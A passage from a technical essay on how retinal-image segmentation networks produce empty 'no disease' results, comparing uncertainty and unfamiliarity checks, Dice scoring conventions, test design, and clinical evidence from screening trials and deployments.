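| Diseased eyes among those flagged (306 in total) | 168 | 199 |

The second detector finds 31 more diseased eyes than the first for almost the same amount of review, even though the first is perfect at detecting unfamiliar images and the second is poor at it.

One reason to use unfamiliarity as the target is practical. Researchers can label a scan as unfamiliar from its origin, without knowing the right diagnosis, and a clinic can check a new camera's photographs for unfamiliarity on the first day. A network's published accuracy also applies only to images like those in its tests, so a correct result on one unfamiliar image is weak evidence about the next. A detector trained on past failures may also miss new kinds of failure.

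However, the harm to patients comes from failed segmentations. Zenk and colleagues point out that every scan from a new hospital is technically unfamiliar, though only some of the segmentations may fail. The usual difficulty in targeting failure is deciding how bad a mask must be to count as failed. Hémon and colleagues set the threshold at a Dice score of 0.7, and Bennett and colleagues relied on readers' judgement. An empty lesion set needs no threshold, because the "no disease" result is wrong exactly when the patient has the disease. Failure is therefore the better target here, and unfamiliarity is one possible sign of it.

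### A leading score that cannot separate empty masks

Choosing failure as the target isn't enough if the test set contains no healthy patients. Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024), in *Soft Dice Confidence*, proposed a score that estimates the Dice score from the network's own probabilities. If $m_i$ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the pixel's lesion probability, the score is

$$\frac{2\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_i p_i + \sum_i m_i}.$$

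A mask of 10 pixels with a probability of 0.8 each, and zero elsewhere, scores 16/18, or 0.89. With probabilities of 0.55, it scores 0.71.

The team tested the score on six tasks, three of which also had unfamiliar images. One task was to segment the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis (MS). On 25 scans from an unfamiliar source, the team could keep the average error as low as on familiar scans by accepting only the 64% with the highest scores, which is as many as a perfect ranking would have allowed. When the team ranked scans by average entropy or by the entropy of the least certain patch, the error never fell that low, however many scans they rejected.

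When the mask is empty, every $m_i$ is 0, so the score is 0 whatever the probabilities are. This is correct if every test image contains a lesion, because an empty mask is then always a complete failure. In the invented clinic, the score would put all 6,634 empty sets in joint last place, including the 6,328 from healthy eyes. The patch score did much worse in the published comparison, but it can give two empty masks different values.

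### What the test sets leave out

Borges and colleagues defend leaving out lesion-free images. They argue that whether an image contains a tumour is a question of detection, and that the quality of an outline matters only once there is something to outline. They also say they know of no published work that includes lesion-free images when measuring segmentation with the Dice score, though a few studies described below do. Their argument is reasonable for researchers who want to compare outlines, but a segment-then-classify pipeline uses the same mask to detect lesions and to outline them, so someone still has to test detection.

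Other test designs also leave out the ambiguous case. In their 2D brain-tumour test, Zenk and colleagues used the slice with the largest tumour from each patient, which is probably the slice least likely to produce an empty mask. Other tests use organs that are always present, such as the liver, and Hémon and colleagues' main figures exclude structures that were missed entirely.

Artificially altered images are another substitute. In *Comparative evaluation of uncertainty estimation and decomposition methods on liver segmentation*, Cangalovic, Thielke and Meine (2023) turned 33 CT scans upside down to imitate how clinical scans can differ from training scans. The network's uncertainty rose, as it should, but turning a scan upside down doesn't hide lesions the way blur can.

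Zenk and colleagues accept realistic artificial images and used four kinds of artificial distortion in the 2D test. They object to artificial masks, which some researchers make by damaging correct ones. An ensemble's disagreement can't be tested on a mask the ensemble didn't produce, and damaged masks may represent failures that never happen in practice. The same objection applies to making a false empty by deleting the lesions from a correct mask, because the photograph stays just as clear.

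### Studies that include lesion-free images

*USE-Evaluator* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) studied 200 CT scans of stroke patients. Early stroke damage is hard to see on CT, and the expert whose masks served as the reference marked nothing in 21 scans. The team treated any mask below 1 millilitre as empty and compared a segmentation network's output with the expert's masks.

| | Expert marked at least 1 ml | Expert marked less |
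|---|---|---|
| Network marked at least 1 ml | 169 | 12 |
| Network marked less | 6 | 13 |

These counts are calculated from the published totals and rates. The expert had marked damage in 6 of the 19 scans (32%) that the network left empty or nearly empty, compared with 87.5% of all scans. An empty or nearly empty result was therefore some evidence, though weak, that the scan showed no damage.

The expert's masks were not a reliable reference either. For the same 200 scans, a second expert produced no empty masks and a third produced 38. Ostmeier and colleagues re-examined the 18 disagreements in the table using further imaging and found that the network had been right in at least 8. Every patient in the study had had a stroke, so none of the empty reference masks came from a healthy person.

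Naga Karthik, McGinnis and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic segmentation of spinal cord lesions in MS*, came closer to the necessary mix. Their 582 patients included some without visible spinal cord lesions, and they tested the network on scans from one familiar site, Munich, and two unfamiliar ones, Boston and San Francisco. The average Dice scores were 0.62 for Munich, 0.51 for Boston and 0.53 for San Francisco. A correct empty mask counted as 1, so these averages depend on the share of lesion-free scans at each site. If correct empty masks made up 20% of one site's scans and 10% of another's, they would add 0.2 to the first site's average and 0.1 to the second's.

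The Munich reference masks may also share some of the network's errors. An earlier network marked many of the scans to save time, and two people corrected its masks. If both the earlier network and the person correcting its mask missed a lone lesion, the reference mask would be empty, and the test would count a wrongly empty segmentation as correct.

| Test | Lesion-free images | Missing for the ambiguous case |
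|---|---|---|
| Ostmeier and colleagues, stroke CT | Patients with no visible damage | Healthy people, unfamiliar scans |
| Naga Karthik and colleagues, spinal cord MRI | Patients with no visible lesion | Healthy people, a separate result for empty masks |
| Vasiliuk and colleagues, brain MRI | Healthy people | Healthy people scanned in the same way as the training patients |
| Shen and colleagues, tumour MRI | Tumour-free slices | Familiar types of tumour |
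| Uddin and colleagues, retinal photographs | Healthy eyes, at the screening stage | Segmentation results for those eyes |

The last gap could be the easiest to close, because Uddin and colleagues already have the photographs of healthy eyes and the lesion networks. They could count how often the networks return an empty set for healthy eyes and for diseased eyes.

### Scoring an image with nothing to mark

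Including lesion-free images raises the 0/0 problem again, now between the network's mask and the reference. Researchers handle it in different ways, and their choice can greatly change the average Dice score. Suppose a network processes 60 healthy and 40 diseased images. It correctly marks nothing in 54 healthy images and makes false marks in the other 6. It misses every lesion in 8 diseased images and reaches a Dice score of 0.6 on each of the other 32.

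| A correct empty mask | Calculation | Average Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as 1 | (54 + 19.2)/100 | 0.73 |
| Counts as 0 | 19.2/100 | 0.19 |
| Is left out | 19.2/46 | 0.42 |
| Never occurs, because the test has no healthy images | 19.2/40 | 0.48 |

Naga Karthik and colleagues used the first rule. Borges and colleagues adopted the second for mathematical convenience, not as a way of scoring healthy patients. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) uses the third, under which a healthy image affects the average only if the network marks something in it. Adding healthy patients to the test can therefore lower the score but not raise it. None of the four averages shows that 8 of the 62 empty masks, or 13%, came from diseased patients.

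*Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) found that open-source programs treat empty masks inconsistently when they measure the distance between two outlines. If only one mask is empty, that distance is infinite, and some researchers replace it with a fixed penalty. Naga Karthik and colleagues avoided a widely used program for MS lesions because it returns no proper score when the reference is empty, even if the network has marked false lesions.

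Hartmann, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *MISM*, proposed a combined measure. It is the Dice score if the reference contains a lesion. If the reference is empty, it is

$$\frac{0.1\,T}{0.1\,T + 0.9\,F},$$

where $T$ is the number of pixels correctly left unmarked and $F$ the number falsely marked. If a network falsely marks 5,000 of 60,000 pixels, it gets 0.55, while the plain share of correct pixels would be 0.92. But in a photograph of a million pixels, one false microaneurysm of 13 pixels still leaves a score of 0.9999, although it changes the grade from healthy to mild.

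For a diagnosis, counting images is more useful than averaging scores. *MeshMetrics* (2025), a program for measuring segmentations, flags each case where one or both masks are empty so researchers can report them separately. It gives two empty masks the best possible score, though according to the paper, many such cases can dominate an average. Ostmeier and colleagues recommend setting a minimum volume for each medical use and scoring anything smaller as a yes-or-no question about the whole image. Their limit of 1 millilitre suits strokes, but in diabetic retinopathy the limit would have to be smaller than one microaneurysm, because a single one changes the grade.

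### A test that would decide between the methods

A decisive test needs healthy and diseased patients, photographed both with cameras used for the system's training images and with new ones. Ideally, the clinic would photograph each patient with both kinds, so that the two groups of images contain the same amount of disease. Specialists who haven't seen the system's output would examine the eyes directly through widened pupils, because a reference based on the photographs would miss any lesion they don't show. The test should keep poor-quality photographs and include many eyes with mild disease.

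The researchers would run the segmentation once and keep only the images with an empty set. Every method would then process the same images, with a threshold fixed in advance, and either accept the "no disease" result or withhold it. Let $y_i$ be 1 if patient $i$ has the disease and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the method accepts the result. For $N$ empty sets, the two numbers to report are

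$$\text{disease among accepted} = \frac{\sum_i a_i y_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad \text{share withheld} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i.$$

A clinic needs both, because a method that withholds nearly everything can easily avoid errors among the few results it accepts. For the invented clinic, the assumptions made so far give these values:

| Method | Share withheld | Disease among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.6% |
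| Withhold results at random | any | 4.6% |
| Require visible anatomy | 5% | 3.8% |
| Best image check designed for segmentation | 12% | 3.1% |
| Check that rejects all unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones | 15% | 2.3% |
| The same, with a second lesion threshold | 24% | 1.3% |

The order of the rows depends on those assumptions, and a real test could change it. Repeating the calculation at several thresholds would give a curve for each method, so researchers could compare methods when each withholds the same share of cases.

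The test's mix of patients must also match the clinic's, because a test made up mostly of healthy volunteers would make any method look safe. When the invented network returns an empty set for a familiar image, the risk that the patient has the disease is 2.3% if 30% of patients have it, but 0.3% if only 5% do.

### How many results the test needs

Suppose a method accepts $n$ results and none of the patients turns out to have the disease. If the true share of disease among accepted results were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

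$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the share is below 1%, a clinic therefore needs about 300 accepted results with no diseased patients among them. If one patient is diseased, it needs about 475, and if two are, about 630. These are numbers of patients rather than eyes, because a person's two eyes tend to have the same disease and so aren't independent.

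Three hundred accepted results is a minimum. A method with a true share of 0.5% meets the 1% target but has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 results. With 2,000 accepted results, the upper limit stays below 1% if no more than 12 of the patients have the disease, and the same method would pass about 79% of the time.

The clinic has to count unfamiliar images separately. In the invented clinic, the best image check designed for segmentation accepts 5,637 empty sets from familiar images and 217 from unfamiliar ones. A random sample of 300 accepted results would contain about 11 from unfamiliar images. Finding no disease among those 11 patients gives an upper limit of 24% on the disease rate, which is as high as the risk the example assigns to unfamiliar images without any check.

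To reach 300 accepted results from unfamiliar images, the clinic would have to process about 13,800 photographs from its ordinary patients. If it collected photographs from new cameras and other sites, about 1,100 would be enough. Comparing two methods also requires enough false empties. If a method detects half of 100 false empties, its measured detection rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish it from a method that detects 55%.

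## What a mistaken or withheld "no disease" means for patients

A good test can measure how many "no disease" results a method withholds and how much disease remains among those it accepts. But how many healthy people a clinic should refer to find one diseased eye depends on what each kind of error does to the patient, which such a test doesn't measure.

### After a false empty and after a false alarm

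A patient whose image is wrongly reported as free of lesions goes home without a follow-up appointment. In England, the screening programme's *Diabetic eye screening DES care pathway* sets the next invitation at 12 or 24 months for people whose results need no referral. Many patients stay away longer. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which fewer than half of people with diabetes kept to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. If software alone makes the decision, nobody looks at the photograph in the meantime.

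A false alarm sends a healthy patient to a clinician, who examines the eye and can correct the mistake. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that such referrals therefore don't increase the risk of unnecessary treatment. But they take up the patient's time and an appointment that someone with the disease might need.

The harm from a wrongly empty segmentation depends on how advanced the disease is. The American guideline of 2017, which Abràmoff and colleagues summarise, recommends a yearly examination for eyes with mild retinopathy or none, more frequent visits for moderate retinopathy, and immediate evaluation for anything worse or for swelling at the centre of the retina. Under this guideline, a patient with a single microaneurysm would return after a year whether or not the network found it. In England, where people without retinopathy can go two years between screenings, the same miss could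 double the wait. A patient with new vessels needs to see a doctor immediately and, if the network misses them, could lose sight before the next screening.

Most wrongly empty segmentations come from eyes with few lesions, so most of them probably do little harm within a year. The dangerous exceptions are eyes whose only signs of disease are types the network was not trained to segment, and eyes with many lesions that the network misses entirely because the image is blurred or comes from an unfamiliar camera.

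### A trial in which software decided alone

The 2018 trial tested IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician reading the images. Its maker, IDx, paid for the trial, and an outside contractor kept the company away from the software and the results until the end.

IDx-DR resembles a segment-then-classify pipeline. Separate detectors search regions of the photograph for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, rather than producing a mask for each lesion type. A second trained program combines their outputs to decide whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If all the detectors respond weakly to a diseased eye, this program can make the same mistake as a classifier that receives an empty list of lesions.

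A quality program runs first. It checks focus, colour balance and exposure, and whether the photographs show the right part of the retina. Staff at ten primary care practices, none of whom had photographed eyes before, followed this procedure after four hours of training:

1. Take two photographs of each eye and submit all four.
2. If the quality program rejects them, try again, up to three attempts in all.
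3. If it still rejects them, widen the pupils with eye drops and make up to three more attempts.
4. If those fail too, record "insufficient quality" as the result.

For comparison, professional photographers took wider photographs and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) with another camera, and expert graders read them. The table covers the 852 participants with a complete expert grade. Some counts are calculated from the published totals.

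| Result from IDx-DR | Participants | With more than mild retinopathy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 238 | 173 | 73% |
| Not detected | 581 | 25 | 4.3% |
| Insufficient quality | 33 | 10 | 30% |

If the system had returned "not detected" for the 33 participants with unreadable photographs, 35 of 614 such results would have been wrong (5.7%). By rejecting those photographs, the quality program spared ten people with disease from false reassurance. It also sent on 23 people without disease, or 2.3 for each person with it, which is a small burden. It did not help the other 25 people with disease, because it had accepted their photographs. The graders saw sight-threatening disease in the photographs of 38 participants whom IDx-DR had assessed, and the system missed only one of them.

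The trial has limits as evidence about false empties. Some recruitment targeted people with high blood sugar, so disease was more common than in an ordinary practice. Abràmoff and colleagues also excluded anyone who had had laser treatment, so the trial didn't test eyes whose only sign of disease is laser scars. Another 40 participants had no complete expert grade. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would fall from 87% to 81%.

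### Deployed systems in Thailand and London

The final rejection rate in the US trial was as low as 3.9% (33 of 852) largely because participants had repeated attempts. Only 65% passed on the first try, and 24% needed eye drops.

Clinics in Thailand had more trouble. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a system from Google. Google's network grades the whole photograph and does not list lesions, so the clinics had no empty list to interpret, but they faced the same problem of unreadable photographs. Beede and colleagues describe how clinics with few resources struggled to take photographs that met the system's quality thresholds. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of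 the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work.

A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), used a deep-learning system at nine primary care sites and gave patients their results on the spot. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) puts the share of rejected images in that study at 8% to 39%. The study excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed, so failed imaging was probably somewhat more common in the whole population.

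England's programme doesn't yet let software decide alone, but researchers have tested how software might sort the photographs before people see them. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight commercial systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The comparison used only the systems' final answers, so it covers unreadable images whether or not a system segments lesions. The researchers counted an answer as positive if the system reported disease, could not assess the image or failed technically. Under this plan, a person would look at every positive case, so an unreadable photograph would lead to "no disease" only if the software failed to recognise it as unreadable.

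Across the systems, sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% for disease that needs referral and was at least 95.8% for proliferative retinopathy. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people without visible retinopathy. Retinal Physician reports that England screens about 2.2 million people a year and that 65.4% of them have no visible retinopathy. The system with the fewest false alarms would therefore send photographs of about 62,000 of these healthy people to human graders each year, and the system with the most would send photographs of about 880,000.

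Counting unreadable images as positive makes sensitivity harder to interpret. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy*, which pools studies of retinal photography, describes a study that reported a sensitivity of 98%, or 85.7% without the ungradable images. The higher figure is a fair measure of how often diseased patients reach a person, but it is misleading as a measure of how often software misses disease in photographs it has accepted, which is how most false empty results arise.

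### Cataract, small pupils and advanced disease

Withholding results would lead to few unnecessary referrals if unreadable photographs came mostly from diseased eyes. The evidence that they do is mixed, though there is strong evidence that cataract and small pupils make photographs unreadable.

In the US trial, 48% of the 73 participants without a full set of results had a clouded lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of the others. The 73 include the 40 people without a complete expert grade, so the figure doesn't describe rejection by the software alone. The evidence on small pupils comes from comparing images taken with and without eye drops that widen the pupil. In the meta-analysis, an average of 17.8% of images were ungradable without drops and 6.1% with them. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, which used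 a hand-held camera on 700 patients, the share with at least one ungradable eye fell from 31.0% to 11.4% after drops. The share for whom both graders found both eyes ungradable fell from 12.0% to 1.1%. Even the full reference examination was impossible in 40 eyes, 37 of which had an advanced cataract or similar clouding of the lens.

The share of ungradable photographs also depends on who takes them and where. The Hospitalist reports that in US clinics, 42.5% of photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialty clinics. In Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) found 26.7% of images ungradable with a camera designed to work without pupil-dilating drops. After the researchers excluded people with eye conditions that prevented a good photograph, 11.7%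 of the 1,357 participants left had no gradable eye.

Four sets of figures bear on whether unreadable photographs hide more disease.

| Group | Disease among people or images with poor or unreadable photographs |
|---|---|
| US trial of IDx-DR | 30% had more than mild retinopathy, against 24% of those with readable photographs |
| Scotland, people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes | 14% of those readable at the next screening had retinopathy |
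| US programme for American Indians and Alaskan Natives | 2.6% had proliferative retinopathy and 2.9% swelling at the centre of the retina |
| DDR collection, worst-quality group | 81.9% had referable disease |

The Scottish figures come from *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*. Of 3,567 people with unreadable photographs at their first screening, 2,198 had no retinopathy at the next one, 356 had some, and 1,013 were unreadable again. Nobody knows how much disease those 1,013 had. The third row comes from *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, which followed 799 patients who had a full eye examination within a year of an unreadable photograph. It concludes that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them, though milder retinopathy might be. That count excludes patients who skipped the examination. The DDR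 figure, cited earlier from Sulman and colleagues, is very different from the others. DDR is a research collection, so its mix of patients may not match that of a screening programme. In the US trial, the difference between 30% and 24% is based on ten people, and the true share among unreadable participants could be between about 16% and 49%.

In routine screening, an unreadable photograph seems to be weak evidence of disease. The better reason to withhold a "no disease" result is that finding no lesions in such a photograph hardly lowers the probability that the patient has the disease.

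Withheld results also affect some groups of patients more than others. The Scottish patients with unreadable photographs were 72 years old on average. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, a study of volunteers in a large British health project, found that people with ungradable images were older, poorer, more often non-White and had more illnesses than the other volunteers. Some of them will find it harder to attend an extra appointment.

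### Rules for photographs that nobody can read

The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme, in guidance updated in March 2026, requires positive evidence that a photograph is good enough. The fovea and the whole optic disc must lie well inside the picture, with small branching vessels visible near the fovea and fine vessels visible on the surface of the disc. Requiring visible fine vessels is a much stricter test than finding the disc.

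Graders record every lesion they can see even if the photographs are inadequate. What the software does next depends on the findings:

| Findings in inadequate photographs | Grade from the software |
|---|---|
| No retinopathy, mild retinopathy, or treated and stable proliferative retinopathy | Ungradable |
| Disease at the centre of the retina, more severe non-proliferative retinopathy, or active proliferative retinopathy | The usual referral grade |

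Blur often hides lesions and seldom creates them, so a lesion seen in a poor photograph still counts as a finding, but seeing none doesn't rule out disease. A segment-then-classify pipeline could apply this rule by keeping its disease grades for poor images and withholding only "no disease".

The person taking the photographs must first try to get gradable ones by repositioning the patient, using the camera's small-pupil setting or photographing around a cloudy patch. A senior grader then chooses between a new appointment, an examination at a slit lamp (a microscope for looking into the eye), referral to a hospital, and exclusion from screening. Under the care pathway, patients with two ungradable eyes go on to the slit-lamp examination.

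In the United States, the FDA set similar conditions for IDx-DR. Its 2018 decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, warns that a patient who still has no result after eye drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as cataract, and should see an eye specialist. Whenever the system gives no result, staff should retest the patient immediately or refer them. Under the general regulation for such software, in eCFR's *Title 21*, makers must report performance for each output, warn users about factors that affect image quality and train them to take good photographs. The regulation doesn't say what should happen to a patient whose image is unreadable, so that instruction comes from the conditions for each device.

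These rules cover photographs that are too poor to read, but not sharp ones from an unfamiliar camera. The FDA addressed that problem for IDx-DR by authorising it for a single camera model. EyeArt, an ensemble of networks that returns "ungradable" as a separate output, is similarly restricted to named Canon cameras, according to Innolitics. Restricting the camera removes one source of unfamiliar images without a detector, but the disease or the patient can still be unfamiliar.

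### The number of healthy people per diseased eye

The invented clinic can illustrate the downside of withholding a "no disease" result. It has 6,634 empty sets, 306 of them from diseased eyes. Suppose a check flags 80% of the empty sets from unfamiliar images and 10% of those from familiar ones, whether or not the eye is diseased. The counts below are rounded.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
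| Empty sets | 5,934 | 700 | 6,634 |
| Withheld | 593 | 560 | 1,153 |
| Diseased eyes among those withheld | 14 | 134 | 148 |
| Healthy eyes among those withheld | 580 | 426 | 1,005 |
| Healthy eyes per diseased eye found | 42 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

The clinic withholds about 1,153 results, or 17% of its empty sets. Withholding them lowers the disease rate among the accepted results from 4.6% to 2.9%, but 158 diseased eyes still get "no disease".

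The average of 6.8 healthy people per diseased eye covers two groups of images with very different rates of disease. More than half of the withheld results come from familiar images, but these contain only 14 of the 148 diseased eyes. If the check flagged only unfamiliar images, the clinic would withhold 560 results and find 134 diseased eyes. Disease among accepted results would then be 2.8%, slightly lower than when some familiar images are flagged too, because the familiar images no longer withheld have less disease than the average accepted result. But the clinic would also miss 14 more diseased eyes, so it should look at the number of missed eyes as well as this percentage.

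Suppose the clinic is willing to send on at most $m$ healthy people for each diseased one. If a group of empty sets has a disease risk of $p$, withholding them sends on $(1-p)/p$ healthy people per diseased person. The clinic should withhold the group's results if

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \le m, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p \ge \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

With $m = 10$, the limit is a risk of 9.1%. The clinic would withhold "no disease" for unfamiliar images, where the risk is 24%, and accept it for familiar ones, where the risk is 2.3%. Withholding it for familiar images would make sense only if $m$ reached 42, and the clinic would then withhold it for all 5,934 of them.

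$m$ has no general value because it depends on the harm of a miss and the burden of the next step. The harm depends mostly on how severe the missed disease is. Suppose only one in five false empties hides disease that needs referral before the next screening. The 1,153 withheld results would then contain about 30 such eyes, and for each one the clinic would send 38 other people to the next step instead of 6.8. For unfamiliar images alone, the figure would be 20. A clinic might accept that number if the next step is a quick look at the photograph, but refuse it if the next step is a day at a hospital.

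### A new photograph, a human reader or a referral

Taking a new photograph is the easiest response while the patient is still there, and the results with eye drops show that it often works, but it helps only if the first photograph was poor. If the problem is an unfamiliar camera, a second picture from it will have the same problem, and the system may miss a lone microaneurysm again in a second sharp picture. The quality program in IDx-DR can show the operator whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, which helps more with the next attempt than a bare rejection would.

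A human reader can help with sharp but unfamiliar photographs, because a change of colour that causes a network to fail may not affect a person's judgement. Reading all 1,153 withheld photographs at an assumed two minutes each would take about 38 hours. Readers also make mistakes, particularly with poor photographs. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, the third of three graders judged 105 images ungradable. The first grader had accepted 46 of them and found no retinopathy in 34. If a clinic passes unreadable photographs to such a reader, a withheld result could become a false "no disease". The reader therefore needs the option to answer "ungradable" and training in when to use it.

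Experienced readers detect most serious disease. Rudnicka and colleagues report that first-line graders in two London programmes correctly referred 96.4% of cases of active proliferative retinopathy. The rate was 99.4% in the youngest patients and 91.7% in those aged 75 or over, in whom cataracts may obscure the retina.

Human readers can also check a sample of the results that the clinic accepts. In the English triage model that Retinal Physician describes, people review all positive cases and a random 10% of the negative ones. If the invented clinic did this before any other check, readers would review 663 empty sets and find about 31 of the 306 diseased eyes. They would miss most of the diseased eyes, but the clinic could estimate its rate of false empties to within about 1.6 percentage points and notice if a new camera raised it.

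Referral gives the most reliable answer if the patient attends. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a standard referral. Adults may behave differently. If 22% of the 1,153 patients in the hypothetical clinic attended, and attendance were unrelated to disease, doctors would find about 33 of the 148 diseased eyes. When staff can resolve a withheld result during the same visit, they avoid losing that patient to a missed referral.

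The three responses therefore work best in sequence. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a US institution that screened 1,052 patients this way. If IDx-DR could not grade the first photographs, staff used eye drops and tried again. The procedure also included a human reading. Only eyes that remain unreadable or look diseased then need a referral.

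Staff also have to take the warnings seriously. The nurses in Thailand were frustrated when the system rejected photographs in which they saw no disease, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing them. They would often have been right about the patient. In the US trial, 23 of the 33 people with unreadable photographs had no more than mild retinopathy. A nurse who overrode every such warning would usually see no bad consequence, because the harm to the other ten would appear months later, if the clinic learned of it at all. Editing a photograph until it passes is even riskier, because the edited photograph can pass the quality check while a lesion remains hidden.

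*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that hospital workers at Duke University had learned to dismiss pop-up warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because there were so many. This is an anecdote from another field, and it doesn't say how often staff at a retinal clinic would dismiss warnings. In the invented clinic, about one in eight of the 1,153 warnings concerns a diseased eye. If staff ignored half of the warnings at random, they would find 74 diseased eyes instead of 148, and the rate of disease among accepted results would rise from 2.9% to 3.8%. If the clinic dropped the warnings for familiar images, about one in four of the remaining warnings would be right, and staff would have less reason to ignore them.
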